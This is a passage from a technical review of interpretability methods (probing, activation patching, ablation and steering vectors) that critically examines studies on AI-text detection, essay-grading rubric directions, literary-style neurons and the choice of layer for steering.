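The probes' median scores correspond to an AUC of about 0.83 for short chat messages, 0.97 for newspaper passages and above 0.99 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance and sometimes well below it. Laubrock computed the AUC for these answers from how much higher a model scored "AI" than "human". On the newspaper passages, the chat version of Qwen3-8B had an AUC of about 0.24, so it generally rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

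A general bias towards one answer can't produce an AUC below 0.5, because it would shift the preference for all texts equally. Qwen3 must have been responding to real differences between the texts but associating them with the wrong class. The probes don't demonstrate deep knowledge of AI writing, though, because a classifier that used only word frequencies reached about 0.89 on the chat messages, better than the median probe.

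Another experiment is more convincing because the decodable information stayed the same while the answers changed. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. In every base model (before training on example dialogues), probes on the last token of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly. The base models' own answers had an AUC of about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and about 0.27 for Apertus. After training on example dialogues, both were above 0.99.

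To locate the change, Laubrock gave the same statement to the base and trained versions, so every token had a counterpart, and moved activations from one version to the other. Replacing the activations at every position is informative here, unlike in ordinary patching, because it combines the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other.

In OLMo 2, copying the trained version's activations at the statement's tokens into the base version transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16, and none from layer 20 onward. Copying the activations at the tokens after the statement transferred 37% at layer 12 and 97% at layer 16. In Apertus, copying at the statement's tokens transferred at most 23% at any layer, while copying at the tokens after it transferred 96% as early as layer 10. Patching only layer 16 would have suggested that training had changed mainly what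 happens after the statement in both models. It would have missed that in OLMo 2 much of the improvement was in the statement's own tokens a few layers earlier.

Even results from the full set of layers need careful interpretation. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement have already taken in information from it, so replacing the statement's tokens at that layer may have no effect even if the statement was essential. Patching the tokens after the statement carries over all the information they have accumulated so far, regardless of which layer added it.

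The same gap could exist in essay grading. A probe may predict the human score well from a model's activations even when the model itself gives poor scores, and we can't tell from the probe alone whether the model ignores the information or uses it in the wrong direction. Comparing the model's own scores with the probe's on the same essays is an easy first step before patching.

### Backups, unnatural activations and the choice of texts

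Restoring and removing the same component can lead to opposite conclusions. If two heads each carry information about whether an essay contains a grammatical error, and later layers need only one of them, setting either head to zero changes nothing because the other still supplies the information. Removing heads one at a time therefore finds neither. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings back the clean grade, so patching finds both. If the later layers needed both heads, removing either would seriously disrupt the grade, but restoring only one might recover little of it. Running the test in both directions, and on groups of heads as well as single ones, reduces the risk of missing a component in these cases.

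BERT's recovery of erased part-of-speech information shows that compensation also happens across layers. Erasing a property at several successive layers would prevent some of this recovery, but it would also do more general damage to the model. As more layers are edited, it therefore becomes more important to compare the results with those from removing random directions at the same layers.

Patching, like ablation, can put a model in a state it never normally reaches. When Laubrock placed the first eight layers of the trained Apertus below the upper layers of its base version, the combination judged the authorship of textbook summaries with an AUC of about 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the base version and 0.49 for the trained version. Some of the drop therefore came from the combination itself. On simple factual questions, such combinations stayed close to the range of the two original versions.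 This is reassuring about the method in general, but those answers were far from chance and therefore harder to disturb.

Replacing activations with ones from a similar text usually disrupts the model less than setting them to zero, because the replacements are activations the model actually produces. Some disruption remains, because the restored activation is combined with corrupted activations that don't normally occur with it.

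Finally, patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the chosen texts. If both summaries are equally formal, a head that measures formality has the same output in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing even if the grade depends heavily on formality. Comparing a formal version with an informal one would reveal this head, but it would also reveal heads that respond to sentence length or rare words if the versions differ in those too. To locate formality, researchers could build several sets of pairs, some with longer sentences in the formal version and others with longer sentences in the informal version, and keep only the heads that respond to formality in the same direction in every set.

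## Steering and ablating the located directions and neurons

Steering or ablation may change a model's output for reasons other than the property the researcher targeted. Steering along a "grammar" direction might raise an essay's score because the direction encodes grammar, because it encodes good writing in general, or because steering in almost any direction would have raised the score.

### Building and scaling a direction

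The usual way to build a direction is to average the activations of texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

During a run, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv.

Suppose activations at some layer average (3, 1) for formal texts and (1, 1) for informal texts. The difference v is (2, 0), so adding αv with α = 1 moves an informal text from (1.2, 0.7) to (3.2, 0.7). A negative α moves a text in the informal direction. If α is too large, the model produces nonsense.

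A vector that is large relative to the activations at one layer can be small relative to those at another. For example, a vector of length 5 is a tenth as long as an activation of length 50 but a fortieth as long as one of length 200. Huang and colleagues therefore scaled each direction to length 1 and multiplied it by α times the average activation length at that layer.

The weights of a trained probe can be a poor direction for steering, because the best direction for detecting a property isn't always a good one for changing it. Suppose the first dimension of an activation rises with both formality and text length, while the second rises only with length. A good probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel out length, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction gives later layers an activation that represents more formal but also shorter text. If the formal and informal texts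 are equally long on average, the difference between their mean activations is along the first dimension only, so adding it doesn't change the represented length.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes. They compared them at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could score higher just by disrupting the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe directions were. This count includes ties, so the separation may be less universal than it suggests. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or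 disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

### Three comparisons for a steering claim

Suppose steering along a grammar direction raises essay scores by 0.3 points. Steering along any direction can change the score, so the first comparison is with a random direction of the same length. If the random direction lowers the score by 0.1 points, the grammar direction did 0.4 points better.

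The second comparison is with a mismatched property. If a vocabulary direction built in the same way raises the score of an essay with bad grammar by 0.29 points, the grammar direction's 0.3-point gain is hardly evidence of anything specific to grammar. For an author's style, the equivalent is a vector built from another author's texts.

The third comparison is with a direction for general quality, built from essays with high and low overall scores. If this direction works as well as the grammar direction, the grammar direction may only be a version of it. All three directions should have the same length and be added to the same layer.

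### Rubric directions in 25 essay scorers

Huang and colleagues made versions of all three comparisons. They used 25 base models (models without instruction training) with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters, and 75 responses from the Taiwanese English test: 21 sets of short answers, 24 emails and 30 essays. They recorded activations at the last token of the grading prompt, where the model would write its score.

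After correction for the number of layers, the best layer predicted human scores better than a shuffled-label baseline in all 25 models for the essays, 22 for the emails and 9 for the short answers. The average peak R² was 0.77 for the essays, 0.63 for the emails and 0.43 for the short answers. There were fewer short answers than essays, and they averaged 47 words compared with 214, so their weaker result may partly reflect a lack of data. The R² at the last layer was typically about two thirds of the peak.

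To build the rubric directions, they took 26 highly rated responses and had Llama 3.3 damage each on one criterion at a time, which gave 104 damaged versions. Each direction is the average activation of the originals minus the average activation of the damaged versions, computed from only 5, 9 or 12 pairs, depending on the task.

They then checked whether a criterion's direction was more similar to the same criterion's direction in the other tasks than to other criteria's directions in its own task. This was true in 99% of the cases they could measure reliably for essays and 90% for emails, but only 6% for short answers. In the two longer tasks, the models therefore represented the criteria at least partly separately. The separation varied a lot between pairs of criteria. After correction for noise, the directions for grammar and argument relevance had a cosine similarity of −0.10, compared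 with 0.61 for cohesion and vocabulary.

Finally, they added the directions at one layer while the model graded the damaged responses. The outcome was the model's probability-weighted overall score.

| Direction added | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Matching criterion, for five of the six criteria | +0.17 to +0.36 |
| Overall quality, from the probe for human scores | +0.13 |
| Criterion with the part shared by all criteria removed | −0.10 |
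| Random | −0.10 |

The sixth criterion, argument relevance, had no detectable effect. For the others, the matching direction clearly did better than a random one, but hardly better than a mismatched one. Its average advantage over the mismatched direction was 0.0074 points (95% confidence interval 0.0036 to 0.0117), or 1.74% of the average size of the matching effect. Huang and colleagues had defined a meaningful advantage as more than 0.05 points or 10%.

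Among the four criteria that moved the score and had reliable directions, the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of the ten available comparisons. The individual comparisons are much less precise than the overall average. For grammar against vocabulary, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.112 points, so a meaningful advantage is still possible.

Noise in the directions could also hide some selectivity. In the most reliable quarter of cases, the matching advantage rose to 8.3%, which was still small. In the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters, the advantage was 1.9%, so poor grading doesn't explain the result.

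The table suggests that most of the effect comes from what the criteria have in common. Without the shared part, a criterion's direction did no better than a random one. When the researchers removed only the overlap between two criteria, both directions still raised the score by 0.19 and 0.18 points more than a random direction did, but the difference between them was within the margin of error.

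### Why the criteria may act alike

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may either merge criteria that the test keeps separate or reproduce the halo effect in human marking. They can't tell which, because the 75 responses have only overall human scores. Separate human scores for each criterion would show how strongly the criteria correlate in human marking.

A third possibility is that the experiment couldn't detect separate criteria even in a model that had them. Suppose a model marks grammar and vocabulary separately and averages the two. An essay with 2 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary gets 3.5, and raising either mark by one point gives 4. The matching direction has no advantage, although the model never confuses the two criteria. It would have an advantage if vocabulary had already reached its ceiling, or if the model gave extra weight to an essay's worst feature. It would be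 more direct to ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary marks and check whether each direction mostly changes the mark for its own criterion.

The shared part of the directions may also reflect the difference between student writing and Llama's rewriting, because only the damaged versions went through Llama.

The direction for overall quality can't be compared fairly with the others either, because it consists of probe weights while they are differences of means. Its weaker effect may just mean that probe weights are worse for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest. Huang and colleagues instead take it as a hint that the models' scores rely more on surface features of language than on the quality that the probe detects.

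Even so, the study is good evidence against assuming that a direction labelled "grammar" gives separate control over how grammar affects the score, but weaker evidence that the models merge the criteria. It covers only one test and one grading prompt, and the models' scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores. Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what a testing company would use, may behave differently.

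Directions for different aspects of an author's style have a similar shared component. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, had a model rewrite samples of an author's writing so that one aspect, such as tone or syntax, became the opposite of the author's. They computed the direction for each aspect by subtracting the rewrites' activation from the original's. All the directions were similar, but after the researchers removed the main shared component, 60% of pairs pointed in partly opposite directions.

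The remainders steered the model's writing away from the author's style when used alone, but helped when added to the shared component. The shared component alone scored 0.267 on a measure of similarity to the target author. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. The aspects therefore contributed something beyond the shared component, unlike the criterion-specific parts in the essay study. However, the shared component may not be the author's style, because every direction contrasts a person's text with a model's rewrites. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model may have shaped this component.

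### Ablating "literary" neurons in GPT-2

*Atomic Literary Styling* also used ablation to test the neurons it had located in GPT-2 Medium. The paper compared Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with imitations by GPT-4. Its claim that style is in the model's late layers has serious problems.

The paper reports that layers 0 to 15 barely distinguish the two sets of texts, but it gives no figures for those layers and analysed only the neurons in layers 16 to 23. Its results therefore can't show that style is mainly in the late layers.

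The reported numbers also conflict. The text gives the largest difference between Melville and the imitations as 1.4 standard deviations, in layer 18, while a table gives 3.12, in layer 21. That table also lists a maximum of 2.41 for layer 23, which is high enough to appear in a second table that ranks the 20 strongest neurons and ends at 2.15, but the second table includes no neurons from layer 23.

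The sample size is doubtful too. The story has about 14,000 words, or perhaps 19,000 tokens. Splitting it into 512-token windows that overlap by 128 tokens should give about 50 windows, but the paper reports 156, which is roughly the number you would get by moving the window forward only 128 tokens each time. If this is what happened, most tokens were counted about four times, and a test that treats the windows as independent could produce t statistics about twice as large as they should be.

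Even with correct numbers, comparing one story with one set of imitations can't isolate literary style. The story and the imitations come from different centuries, and only the story was written by a person. GPT-2 may also have memorised the story. Given its opening words, the unsteered model produced "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men" and "the law-copyists, or scriveners", which almost exactly match Melville's text. Some of the neurons could therefore be responding to memorised text.

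The paper's main result is more valuable. The paper ablated the neurons in layer 21 that best distinguished the two sets of texts, then scored the model's new writing on its share of short words, sentence length and commas. Ablating 50 neurons raised the score by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. The paper concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose don't necessarily help produce it. This warning is sensible, but it also undermines the paper's claim that these neurons show where the model processes style.

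The size of the improvement is much less trustworthy:

| Neurons ablated in layer 21 | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Random variation is a more likely explanation than one neuron out of 4,096 being responsible for 13% of the style and the removal of a second one restoring it. The model samples its words, and the paper describes using only three prompts. In separate tests on one to four layers, ablation lowered the score every time, by 1.8% to 20.7%.

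A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better prose, either, since a rambling sentence full of short words and commas would score well. The paper acknowledges that its measure is simple, but it doesn't compare the result with ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer. If that improved the score as much, the effect would not be specific to literary neurons. I trust the general warning, which other studies support, but not the 25.7% figure.

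### The best layer to probe and the best layer to steer

Research on factual knowledge had already shown that finding information in a model doesn't necessarily reveal where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J. To trace a fact, they added noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "Paris", and patched in the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks. They then used ROME to rewrite the weights of one MLP block so that the model would give a new, false answer.

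Strong tracing effects did not indicate where edits would work best. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. The result is therefore better evidence that edits work at many layers than that tracing identifies the wrong layer. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and models. A successful edit at a layer thus doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there.

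Recent studies disagree about how well probe scores predict the best layer for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards emotions such as joy. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) examines the speaker's sex and age in models that process speech.

| Study | Model | Property | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
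| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, 28 layers | Emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal, 32 layers | Emotion | 25 | 15 |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-4.5, 36 layers | Emotion | 10 | 19 |
| *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* | Whisper | Speaker's sex | 9 | 23 |
| *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* | HuBERT | Speaker's age | 13 | 12 |

In the speech study, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.643 for HuBERT but 0.004 for Whisper, so probe accuracy was a good guide for choosing a layer to steer only in HuBERT.

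Wang and colleagues report that adding vectors at four middle to late layers of Qwen was about 26 times as effective as adding one at the best probing layer. When they steered at only one layer at a time, joy rose by 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a ratio of about seven, though the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. At layer 27, the joy direction did no better than a random one (0.019).

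The Qwen probe was trained to detect emotions in sounds or images and then tested on text, so layer 27 is where emotion was represented most similarly across media, not necessarily where emotion in text was easiest to detect. It is also uncertain whether all three models share a band of layers suited to steering, because steering MiniCPM toward joy at four layers, two of them in that band, had no detectable effect.

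Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found a much closer match between separation and steering. They studied five behaviours, such as flattery and hallucination, in three models. For each layer from 10 to 31, they computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each class along the difference of means. Two classes that are 2 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a d′ of 2.

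On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from the best layer. When the model wrote freely, the result depended on which token positions the researchers had used to build the direction:

| Activations used for the direction | Share of the best improvement |
|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% |
| Last token before the response | 80% |
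| Last token of the response | 33% |

They didn't compare this method with always choosing the same middle layer. If most layers between 10 and 31 work fairly well, almost any choice would achieve a good part of the best improvement. But the method sometimes chose a layer that did much worse than the best one, which the median doesn't show. For example, with directions built from the last token before the response, steering Llama towards hallucination scored 0.44 at the chosen layer and 0.97 at the best one.

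Some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues may come from the measurements. Hundia and colleagues measured how well the classes separate along the same direction they then added. This separation should predict steering better than the accuracy of a separate probe.

The best layer to steer also depends on the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered models towards one-word answers, such as the next day after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a nonlinear probe could identify these answers with 91% accuracy at layer 5, but steering had no effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. The logit lens, which decodes a layer's output as if it came from the last layer, better predicted where steering would work. Its accuracy across layers had a rank correlation between 0.72 and 0.87 with the steering effect, though both tend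 to rise with depth.

Steering at late layers suits one-word answers because a vector added there can directly raise the probability of the right word. This is a disadvantage when generating a whole paragraph, because a vector added after the last layer favours the same words at every position, whether or not they fit. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can adapt its effect to the context.

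A single-layer test can also fail because the effect doesn't last. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at one layer, chosen for its good probe accuracy, didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the effect had faded within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

### Choosing layers for an author's style

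The evidence that probing finds the best layers for steering style is weak. Zhang and colleagues report that both methods pointed to the middle and later layers. Tran and colleagues chose layers 8 to 18 of Llama-3.2-3B because their directions separated the target author from another author best in the middle layers, but this doesn't establish that these layers are best for steering.

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, compared layers by their effect on writing. They used Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, to write abstracts in the style of 203 authors of AI papers. One set of steering vectors came from the difference between each author's abstracts and the model's own abstracts for the same papers. A separate network, trained to reproduce the authors' abstracts, predicted another set. A classifier then guessed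 the author of each new abstract.

| Vectors | Layers | Abstracts attributed to the right author |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 18–20 | 36.0% |
| Difference of means | 20–22 | 35.0% |
| Difference of means | All 36 | 2.5% |
| Predicted by a network | 18–20 | 34.0% |
| Predicted by a network | All 36 | 35.0% |

(The results for the difference of means come from validation texts, and those for the network from test texts.)

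Adding the differences of means at every layer probably failed because their effects accumulated. In layers 18 to 20, each vector was about a third as long as the activation it was added to. The network learned its vectors for all the layers together, so it could control their combined effect. The results from the differences of means alone would have suggested that style must be changed in the middle of the model. The two sets of vectors were also almost at right angles in layers 18 to 20, so neither can be treated as the single direction for an author's style.

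However, the effect on style was small. Without steering, the classifier identified the right author for 31.0% of the test abstracts, apparently from the abstracts' content. Steering with the difference of means raised this to 34.5%, about seven more abstracts out of 203. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that the learned vectors may only make the text more like human writing in general, and the same could be true of the differences of means. Steering each abstract with another author's vector would test this.
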